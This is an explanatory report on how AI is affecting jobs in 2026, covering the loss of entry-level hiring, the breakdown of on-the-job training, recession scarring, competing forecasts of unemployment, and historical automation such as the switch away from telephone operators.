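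Managers who read about the complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing to use AI on a five-point scale. They also rated human oversight of AI's output slightly more important, by 0.15 points. If firms needed fewer juniors only because AI makes each one more productive, the complexity of the work should have made little difference. The result suggests that juniors are vulnerable because of the tasks employers give them, and that firms could protect some entry-level jobs by giving beginners harder work.

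Before the experiment, the managers also said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, with a larger drop for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire fewer beginners but more experienced workers. So AI may hurt experienced workers less than beginners without creating more jobs for them. However, firms don't always do what their managers expect.

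### How juniors pay for their training

Employers have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the workers once they are trained. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem. In *The AI Becker problem*, an essay for Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano explains that employers usually solve it by giving beginners work that brings in money while they learn. A law firm, for instance, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. Garicano's co-author Luis Rayo, in an interview with Kellogg Insight (2026), compares the arrangement to an apprenticeship, in which the master trains apprentices and pays them less than the value of their work.

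If AI reviews the contracts, the associate's work no longer covers the cost of training them. Each firm can then save money by taking on fewer trainees and hoping to hire experts trained elsewhere. If most firms do this, the economy will eventually run short of experts. Garicano and Rayo have modelled when this exchange of work for training breaks down, and Ide has modelled what happens to knowledge if its terms get worse for beginners.

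In Garicano and Rayo's (2025) model in *Training in the Age of AI*, a senior worker sells knowledge to a junior who has no money and gives labour in exchange. AI can do any work below a certain level of skill, and may also make fully trained experts more productive. The outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which a later version of the paper defines as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is below e, the senior has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could make the career path collapse.

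A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid during training but can leave at any time and earn the full value of their output. To keep the junior, the senior must teach quickly enough for the value of the new knowledge to make up for the lost pay. This requires the junior's output to grow at the interest rate, r. If that output starts at x a year and reaches G at graduation, training lasts ln(G/x)/r years, and the work the senior receives is worth x × ln(G/x)/r in today's money. A lower x makes training longer but each year's work less valuable, and the senior gains most when G/x equals e.

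AI raises the skill a junior needs to be useful, because a junior must now outperform it. Suppose a fully trained graduate produces $300,000 a year. Without AI, the senior does best if juniors start out producing about $110,000. If a novice must produce $200,000 to outperform AI, the ratio of graduate to starting output falls to 1.5, training takes about 40% as long, and the senior gains about a quarter less from it. At $250,000, the senior gains less than half as much as without AI. But if AI also makes graduates much more productive, the ratio can stay above e (about 2.7) and the bargain between senior and junior survives.

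Ide's model shows that training can deteriorate even if no entry-level job disappears. It rests on these assumptions:

- People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts.
- Novices have no savings and cannot borrow against future earnings, since a lender cannot repossess expertise. They can accept a wage of zero, but cannot pay an expert to take them on.
- Each expert who produces anything needs more than one novice.
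- Machines do some routine tasks better than novices and cannot do the rest.
- A novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert he or she works for.

There are as many novices as experts, so if each expert who teaches needs five novices, the top 20% of experts employ them all and the rest teach nobody. If automation reduces that number to four, the top 20% employ only 80% of novices, and the others go to experts ranked just below. Every novice still has a job, but a fifth of them have worse mentors. They learn less and later become worse mentors themselves.

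Output rises at first, because machines do the routine work better and more experts are producing. Later growth can be slower, and the loss to future generations can exceed the initial gain. Novices would like to pay for a place with the best experts, but they can only offer labour, which automation has made less valuable.

AI may also lead experts to take on more novices than before, if it saves them so much supervision time that they can run more projects. Their knowledge then spreads faster. New tasks that need people have a similar effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but there are no data yet on where displaced juniors go or whom they learn from, only anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

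This matters more if people need experienced colleagues in order to learn. Ide cites a study of office closures and return-to-office rules at a large American company, in which young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Firms with remote teams also hire fewer beginners. If that is because training people at a distance is difficult, AI is not the only thing that can make employers cut junior hiring.

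### What engineers in South Korea describe

South Korea adopted generative AI at work unusually early. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) cites figures showing that about 52% of Korean workers use it for their jobs, almost double the American rate. Large technology companies there have mostly stopped recruiting new software engineers in yearly groups, and entry-level jobs make up only 4.4% of IT vacancies.

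In March 2026 Yu and Moon interviewed six engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates preparing to enter the profession. They conclude that small bug fixes and routine programming, which used to go to juniors, now go to senior engineers working with AI, a shift they call absorption. Juniors then lose the chance to struggle with unfamiliar problems, which earlier research suggests is important for learning. People who try a problem and fail before a teacher explains it often understand it better than people who hear the explanation first.

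The interviews also suggest that the loss starts at university. When most students use AI for their assignments, a single student will find it hard to do without. Seniors and juniors see the situation so differently that neither group is likely to correct it alone.

These interviews show how the training problem might arise in practice, but they can't show how common it is. Yu and Moon found their 14 participants through their own networks, and none of the juniors had started work as an engineer. The interviews also can't show whether juniors who learn with AI will become worse engineers, which will take years to see.

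### Could AI train beginners, or replace experts next?

AI might also make training cheaper, because a beginner who can ask an AI tutor at any hour may need less of an expert's time. Neither model's baseline allows for this. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. It also points out that the tutor made students complete the reasoning themselves and that the test came straight after the lessons. Nobody checked how the students did later without the tutor.

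An AI tool for work is usually meant to finish the task, so it can raise a beginner's output without teaching the beginner much. Medical educators call it "never-skilling" when trainees rely on AI from the start and so never acquire a skill. The productivity experiments don't settle whether beginners are learning, because they measure what people produce with AI and not what they can do without it. AI could probably help train beginners if employers wanted it to, but employers have the same weak incentive to pay for this as for any other general training.

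Catrinescu argues that senior workers will lose out next. When experts correct AI's drafts or approve its actions, they leave a record that developers can use to train better models, which codifies some of the experts' tacit knowledge. Junior workers with AI can then do tasks that once required an expert, at about a third of the cost. In Catrinescu's model of a firm, demand for juniors is lowest in 2027 and then recovers. Juniors' share of the workforce rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, or to 75% if the firm systematically captures its experts' judgement.

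The timing is speculative. Catrinescu assumed how quickly firms adopt AI and has no data on how quickly tacit knowledge becomes codified. Job advertisements still favour senior workers. Between May 2025 and May 2026, entry-level postings on the jobs site Indeed fell by 7.5% and senior ones rose by 14.7%. But workers with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group. Experienced people may already be losing their jobs, or openings may just be scarce for everyone.

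Even if Catrinescu is right, the recovery would not restore the old career path. More juniors would have jobs, but they could become experts only through work that AI doesn't cover, and there would be less and less of it. Experts can lose skill too. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Doctors whose skills have weakened also have less to teach juniors.

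### What happened to people who started in a recession

Economists call lasting damage from a bad start in the labour market "scarring". The evidence comes mostly from recessions, because people can't choose whether they reach working age during one. Researchers compare people who entered work when unemployment was high with similar people who entered a few years earlier or later.

Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, used a national survey that followed the same people for years to study white American men who graduated around the recession of the early 1980s. Students can put off graduating in a bad year, which would distort the comparison, so Kahn also used their birth year to predict when they would normally have finished. Men who graduated in worse years worked about as much as the others, but they earned less throughout the period studied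 and worked in lower-level occupations. Each additional percentage point of national unemployment cut initial wages by 6 to 7%, according to a summary by the Obama White House, *Birth date, business cycles, and lifetime income*. The loss shrank over time but was still statistically significant after 15 years.

Government records give similar results to surveys, which rely on what people report about their pay. Dahl, DeLeire and Schwabish (2013), in *A Lost Generation?*, linked a survey to Social Security earnings records for people who graduated between 1979 and 1994. They estimate that men initially lost 4 to 7% of their earnings for each percentage point of unemployment.

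*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed Canadian graduates through records that link universities, employers and workers. Those who graduated in a recession started at lower-paying employers and gradually moved to better ones, and their earnings caught up after about ten years. Graduates with stronger qualifications moved quickly and lost less, but the least advantaged sometimes never caught up.

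People without degrees are at least as vulnerable. In *Unlucky Cohorts*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2019) studied Americans who entered the labour market between 1976 and 2015. They found lasting earnings losses, especially among less advantaged entrants, and government support made up only part of these losses. They checked that the results did not simply reflect people moving to another state or delaying their first job. This matters because young people without degrees may account for most of the decline in jobs exposed to AI.

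The damage extends beyond pay. A later summary, *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2023), reports that people who entered work in a downturn had higher rates of disability, fewer marriages and fewer children, and that more of them died of lung, liver and heart disease in middle age. Von Wachter's 2020 survey of this research, *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, also reports more crime and risky drinking, and notes that the earnings gap can close and then reopen in middle age. These later effects are harder to project onto today's graduates than the effects on pay, because they can only be observed in people who started work decades ago.

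According to von Wachter, a typical recession reduces new entrants' earnings by 10 to 15% at first, and the loss fades over 10 to 15 years. Suppose a graduate would otherwise have earned $50,000 a year for ten years, and the recession cuts that pay by 10% in the first year and by one percentage point less each year after. The graduate loses $5,000 in the first year, $500 in the tenth and $27,500 in total, which is a little more than half a year's pay. If the loss starts at 15% and shrinks by 1.5 points a year, the total is $41,250.

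### Is a recession a good comparison?

The evidence from recessions may understate the harm. Recessions end, and the Canadian graduates recovered because better employers started hiring again. If AI permanently removes the jobs through which people enter an occupation, each new class of graduates will face the same problem. Even a slow decline can close an occupation to newcomers if firms don't replace people who leave. The training models add to the concern, because someone who moves to a better employer at 30 can make up for lost pay more easily than for years without a good mentor.

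The comparison with a recession may also overstate the harm, because young people can change field. In a recession they have few places to go, but since 2022 young Americans' employment has grown in the occupations less exposed to AI. *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 16% of current college students have changed their major because of AI. Changing field is harder for a graduate with debts and a finished degree, though, and students have to guess which fields will be safe. Lichtenberg reports that some who chose supposedly AI-proof subjects, such as psychology and social work, are getting a poor financial return.

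The scarring estimates also describe increases in unemployment across the whole economy, and there has been no such increase, so it would be wrong to apply the $27,500 to everyone who graduated after 2022. The estimates are a better guide for beginners who spend a long time out of work or settle for a much worse first job. For them, the main uncertainty is whether hiring will recover.

### Graduates' prospects and feelings in 2026

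Unemployment among recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, fell slightly to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026. That was the lowest rate in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a news report on the New York Fed's latest figures. In March 2019 the rate was 3.6%. Young workers without degrees had a higher rate, 7.2% in the second quarter of 2026, as Wildavsky (2026) notes in *The Misplaced Panic Over "Underemployed" College Graduates*, but graduates' advantage over them is close to the smallest on record.

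Underemployment among graduates rose slightly to 42.5%. The New York Fed counts graduates as underemployed if their job typically doesn't require a degree. The same figure at the end of 2025 was the highest since 2020. But *Class of 2026*, an analysis by EPI, a think tank that studies workers' conditions, points out that the rate is still lower than in some earlier periods. Some of these jobs also pay well or lead to better ones.

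A 2024 study by the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute gives a higher, much-quoted figure of 52% of recent graduates being underemployed. Wildavsky objects that the study left out everyone who went on to a graduate or professional degree, as 38% of college graduates do. The New York Fed includes them.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such an effect in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people who have no degree. The result was the same when they included people who want a job but have stopped looking.

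An average also shows little about how insecure a job search can be before a career has started. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a Georgia Tech engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications in a year and had some 19 interviews but no offer. In a poll of 18-to-34-year-olds reported by Talev in *Youth poll* (2026), only 3% said they had lost a job to AI, while 24% knew someone who had. But the question misses people whom employers never hired.

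Young Americans have become more hostile to AI. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026 and compared their answers with those from a year earlier. The share who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, while excitement fell from 36% to 22% and hope from 27% to 18%. Anxiety held steady at 42%. Among those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37%, and 15% said the opposite.

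Gallup found that young people who use AI more feel better about it, contrary to Lichtenberg's claim that they feel worse. Of those who never use it, 59% said it made them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. But daily users have become less enthusiastic too, with excitement down 18 points in a year.

Many respondents share the economists' concern about training. Eight in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster will make learning harder. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, told Axios for *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that worse prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger. That is plausible but unproven. Nearly half of the respondents were 18 or younger, so many were reacting to a job market they had not yet entered.

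## How soon could job losses become general?

So far, job losses have fallen mainly on people starting their careers. US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, and neither surveyed economists nor surveyed AI company staff expected AI to push many people out of the workforce by 2030. But unemployment is one of the last figures to change when employers need fewer people, so a low rate is weak evidence about the years ahead.

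### Amodei's forecast and its record

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20%. He expected this to happen in one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which published the forecast, describes how it might happen, with companies first no longer creating new jobs, then not replacing people who leave, and finally replacing their staff with AI agents. In this scenario, the public realises what is happening only when it is too late.

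The forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, and about six months of that have passed. The US labour force is roughly 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more people out of work than now. To reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 250,000 a month. It took a financial crisis to raise unemployment from 5% to 10% between the end of 2007 and October 2009.

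Amodei's emphasis has shifted several times since, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was more hopeful and said that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them far more productive. A month later he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

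In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, drew on 18 months of the company's research and wrote that "we don't see significant impact" on the US labour market. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory attributes this to AI's very uneven abilities. Every occupation in the O*NET database includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and people who know their field get better results from it. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027.

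McCrory's statement and Amodei's forecast can both be true, although Lichtenberg treats the first as a rebuttal of the second. McCrory described the present and looked one year ahead, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. McCrory's findings count against the idea that AI is already a general substitute for workers, but they reveal less about beginners whom firms never hired.

Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, also considers a job apocalypse unlikely. In an August 2026 interview with the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he predicted that by 2030 AI would be enormously more capable and productivity would be growing faster, but unemployment would look unremarkable. He still wants governments to act now. He thinks US tax policy pushes firms to replace workers with machines when they could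 use AI to help workers do new things.

### What the national figures show

A falling unemployment rate can hide a weak job market. In November, US employers had 6,000 fewer jobs than in October, although analysts had expected about 90,000 more. Unemployment fell anyway because 178,000 people left the labour force, which includes only those who have a job or are looking for one. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year.

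Weak job growth doesn't necessarily mean that AI is replacing people, though. With net immigration close to zero, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough by most estimates (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

Layoffs are rare. In September employers laid off 1.6 million people, about 1% of all employees, and hired 5.4 million. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

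Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million estimate assumes that growth would have continued at its 2005–2019 rate, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

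Some companies blame AI for layoffs, but their explanations are often doubtful. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examines several such announcements by technology companies. Block, a payments company, said AI allowed it to cut 4,000 jobs, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks employers to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. In a little over a year, only Nespresso did so, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, though employers may have reasons not to tick the box.

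Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and only 2% because of AI they were already using. Workers lost their jobs in both cases, but if the expectations turn out to be wrong, the companies will need to hire again.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed argument for slow change comes from Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. "Normal" here does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They mean that AI will change society through the same slow process. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages:

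1. **Invention.** Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models, and capabilities improve.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn the methods into products, such as an AI code editor. A model can do well in tests and still make a poor product.
3. **Early adoption.** People and firms start to use the products, for instance to make simple apps of their own.
4. **Adaptation.** Firms, schools and laws change to make full use of the technology, as factories did when owners rebuilt them around electricity.

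Each stage has its own speed limits. A better model speeds up invention, but hospitals still have to rewrite their procedures and courts still have to decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They present this as the median outcome and admit they cannot be certain of it.

They tested the argument in June 2026 on software engineering, where AI is especially capable and regulation is light. If AI were going to cause mass layoffs anywhere, it should have done so there. They divide the work into three stages: deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has taken over much of the writing. In a study of 100,000 developers that they cite, AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Federal Reserve economists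 found that employment of software engineers is still growing, although about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

If demand for software stayed the same, even a 30% gain in output per engineer would let firms meet it with 23% fewer engineers (1 / 1.3 = 0.77). Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to rise instead, because people buy much more software when it becomes cheaper. That has been true since the 1950s, but it would not be true of services that customers want in a fixed amount, such as tax preparation.

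Their claim that better AI cannot thin the outer layers much further is a prediction, and partly a political one. They argue that even if AI became reliable enough to work unchecked, law and professional norms could keep people accountable for it. It is unclear whether companies under pressure to cut costs would accept such rules.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, more people began to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. The pair replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a single product should not change anyone's mind about the direction of AI. The same applies to a single impressive model. Their theory is mainly about the later stages, so the relevant evidence is how firms use AI.

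### How far AI has spread

AI is common in American workplaces, but few employees use it daily. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it every day. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

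This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts. Many people have tried AI, but few firms have reorganised enough to profit from it.

Early adoption has been unusually quick, however. Anthropic (2025) reported that the share of US employees using AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use AI reached in two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years of release, but small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, equipment or money to adopt AI.

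Limited AI capability may still be holding firms back too. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests.

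On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so a firm could not safely leave the checking to them. The tasks are a small sample from one research group, and 82% is close enough to the standard that a few more improvements could matter a lot.

### The case for faster change

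Probably the best argument against relying on history is that AI agents might be able to redesign the offices that use them, which electric motors could not do for factories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some researchers imagine a "drop-in remote worker". A firm could give such an agent an email account and a list of duties, as it would a new employee working from home, without reorganising first.

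Partial automation could also speed up further automation, because AI that does some of the work of developing and installing software makes the next system cheaper to introduce. Sceptics answer that regulatory approval and liability would cause delays however capable AI becomes. They also cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date, but the trial shows why users' estimates of their own productivity are poor evidence.

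AI may also speed up invention, because it now helps build its successors. Accounts of how much it helps differ, even within one company. Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in November.

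Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents in 2026, and OpenAI's can browse the web, send email and make purchases, as Fortune reported in December. It is debatable whether these agents are reliable enough to pass his test.

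Fast AI progress would not by itself determine how many jobs remain. The Carnegie Endowment divides the debate by two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect rapid progress, but only Amodei expects job creation to fall behind. Optimists can cite the fact that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, but that change took 78 years and required people to be better than machines at the new work.

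### What economists and AI experts forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, then forecast the participation rate (the share of adults in the labour force), which was 62.6% in 2025.

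| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

The AI experts put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 62%, and the economists put it at 61%. The median respondent in every group expected only small declines in labor force participation by 2030, in line with changes in the population. So the typical AI expert in the survey did not share Amodei's forecast.

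In the rapid-progress scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, which is close to some definitions of superintelligence. Even then, the median economist expected unemployment of only 6% and labour force participation of 59.1% in 2030. The economists attributed about half of the longer-term decline in participation to AI, which the report equates to 10 million jobs. Their reasons for not expecting a larger effect included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build data centres.

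The economists were less certain than their median forecast might suggest. They gave an 80% chance that labour force participation in 2050 would be between 45.5% and 61% if AI progressed rapidly, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The top of that range is close to today's rate, while at the bottom more than half of adults would be outside the labour force. The survey closed before AI progress accelerated in the summer of 2026, so the same economists might now consider rapid progress more likely.

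Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers during the transition, and the McKinsey Global Institute projects that 6 to 16 million may need to change occupation by 2035. Most displaced workers may find other jobs, so neither figure is a forecast of unemployment. In September 2026, Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of disruption. Jassem (2026) draws on them in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* to suggest that a fifth of white-collar jobs could be lost within four years.

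### Does the lack of general job loss mean there is time?

The low number of layoffs is some evidence that there is time before job losses become general, but not strong evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs are expensive, and that a firm can shrink its workforce just as much in a few years by not replacing people who leave. This weakens the case that AI is behind every layoff, but it also means that few layoffs are poor evidence that AI has little effect. SIEPR also warns that AI could be disrupting particular groups without much effect on national totals.

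A recession may be a better test of AI's effect on jobs than any monthly report. US employment in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Goldman's economists think job losses from AI will follow the same pattern, with larger losses after 2027. They do not forecast a recession in 2027, so this test may be some way off.

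Early growth in job losses is also hard to see. Suppose AI displaces 340,000 American workers in 2026, or 0.2% of the labour force. That would be nearly invisible in an economy where employers hire more than five million people a month. By the end of 2030, the total would be 1.7 million if the annual number stayed the same and about 10.5 million if it doubled every year, but the figures for 2026 would be identical in both cases.

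Still, a forecast should lose credibility as its deadline approaches and the predicted event hasn't happened. Suppose someone gave Amodei's forecast a 50% chance and thought that, if it was right, unemployment was equally likely to pass 10% in any month between May 2026 and May 2030. Six months without that happening would lower their estimate only to 47%, but if it still hadn't happened by May 2028, their estimate would be 33%. Anyone who refuses to lower their estimate at all is no longer making a forecast that evidence can test.

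Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls early findings "weak signals" and recommends scepticism towards even the most robust ones. The observations in the table below would be more informative. The dates in the first and last rows come from McCrory, Brynjolfsson and Amodei, and the other dates are rough judgements of when the evidence should be clear.

| By when | Would favour slow change | Would favour rapid, general job loss |
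|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Unemployment is still near 4% | Unemployment rises by a point or more without a recession, most of all in jobs exposed to AI |
| End of 2027 | AI still increases code far more than finished software | Releases catch up with code, and firms employ fewer engineers |
| End of 2028 | Losses in exposed jobs remain limited to beginners | Experienced workers in those jobs lose ground too |
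| Two years after the next recession | White-collar employment has recovered | Other employment has recovered, but white-collar employment has not |
| 2030 | Unemployment is within its usual range | Unemployment has reached 10% or more |

The labour force participation rate had fallen to 61.8% by November 2026, almost a quarter of the way from its 2025 level to the 59.1% that economists expect in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. But ageing also lowers the rate, which makes it a less useful measure of job losses from AI. The share of people in their prime working years who have a job is a better guide, because few of them are retired. McCrory found that this share was near its highest level in decades.

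All these tests rely on AI's effects building up gradually enough to appear in statistics. If recursive self-improvement caused the sharp break that Narayanan treats as an exception, several years of stable employment data would have given little warning of it.

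## Do faster changes hurt workers more than slow ones?

If AI does remove a lot of jobs, a fast loss will probably do more harm than a slow one, because employers will have to dismiss workers, who will then compete for the same vacancies. Slow change also hurts people, but mostly those whom employers never hire, so the harm is harder to see. Economic models give some support to slowing the adoption of a new technology for a few years, and much less to slowing its invention.

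### Dismissals and missing vacancies

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, and 40 of them leave each year to retire or do something else. Employers normally hire 40 replacements. If demand for the work falls by 3% a year, they need 30 fewer people, so they dismiss nobody and hire 10. If demand falls by 10%, they need 100 fewer, so they hire nobody and dismiss 60.

Slow change therefore spares people who already have jobs by shutting out newcomers. American figures since 2022 look like this slow case, since young people have lost ground in exposed jobs mainly because employers have hired less, while layoffs have stayed rare.

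The length of the decline also matters. In both scenarios in the table below, the occupation shrinks to 700 jobs, and 40 people a year leave voluntarily.

| Over ten years | 30 fewer jobs a year for ten years | 100 fewer jobs a year for three years, then stable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers dismissed | 0 | 180 |
| People hired | 100 | 280 |
| Jobs at the end | 700 | 700 |

The fast decline is better for newcomers because normal hiring resumes after three years, although dismissed workers might take some of those jobs. The choice between the two speeds depends on whether it is worse for 180 people to lose their jobs or for 180 others never to get them.

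On pay alone, losing a job looks worse. Economists study mass layoffs because a firm in trouble dismisses good and bad workers alike, so the workers' own ability is unlikely to explain what happens to them afterwards. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms had long-term losses of about 25% of their earnings a year. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that American men with at least three years in a job lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' pay over 20 years if they lost that job in a mass layoff when national unemployment was below 6%.

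The recession graduate in the earlier example lost a little more than half a year's pay. The comparison is rough because the groups and methods differ, and it leaves out the training people miss when they never enter an occupation. Still, it suggests that a slow decline costs people less in total, even though it keeps more of them from entering the occupation.

Davis and von Wachter also found that men who lost their jobs when unemployment was above 8% lost 2.8 years' pay, twice as much. This is some of the best evidence that speed matters in itself. Suppose other employers in a town can absorb 60 displaced workers a year. If 60 people lose their jobs in each of three years, nobody waits. If all 180 lose them in the first year, 60 find work at once, 60 wait a year and 60 wait two years. Together, the same number of people spend 180 more years out of work. But recessions also reduce vacancies,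 so competition among displaced workers probably explains only part of the difference.

### The telephone operators

Automation has rarely come as suddenly as it did for American telephone operators. In 1920, operators connected nearly every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most were young, white, American-born women, and about 4% of working women in that group were operators. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began installing equipment that let callers dial for themselves. Each exchange took two or three years to prepare, but the changeover took only minutes, and afterwards the company needed far fewer operators.

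Similar cities switched at different times, so researchers can separate the effect of the machines from that of other changes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared young women in successive censuses across 2,845 small and medium-sized cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by women that age. Because turnover was high, many more than 2% would have worked as operators at some point.

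To find out what happened to women who already had the job, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Because most of the women changed their names when they married, the researchers used family trees compiled by genealogists. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not switched, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

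Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 4 percentage points less likely to be working. For those who had been over 25, the difference was about 7 points. Among women who still worked, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had found work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

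The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or took restaurant jobs, which paid less. Those under 21 moved mostly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

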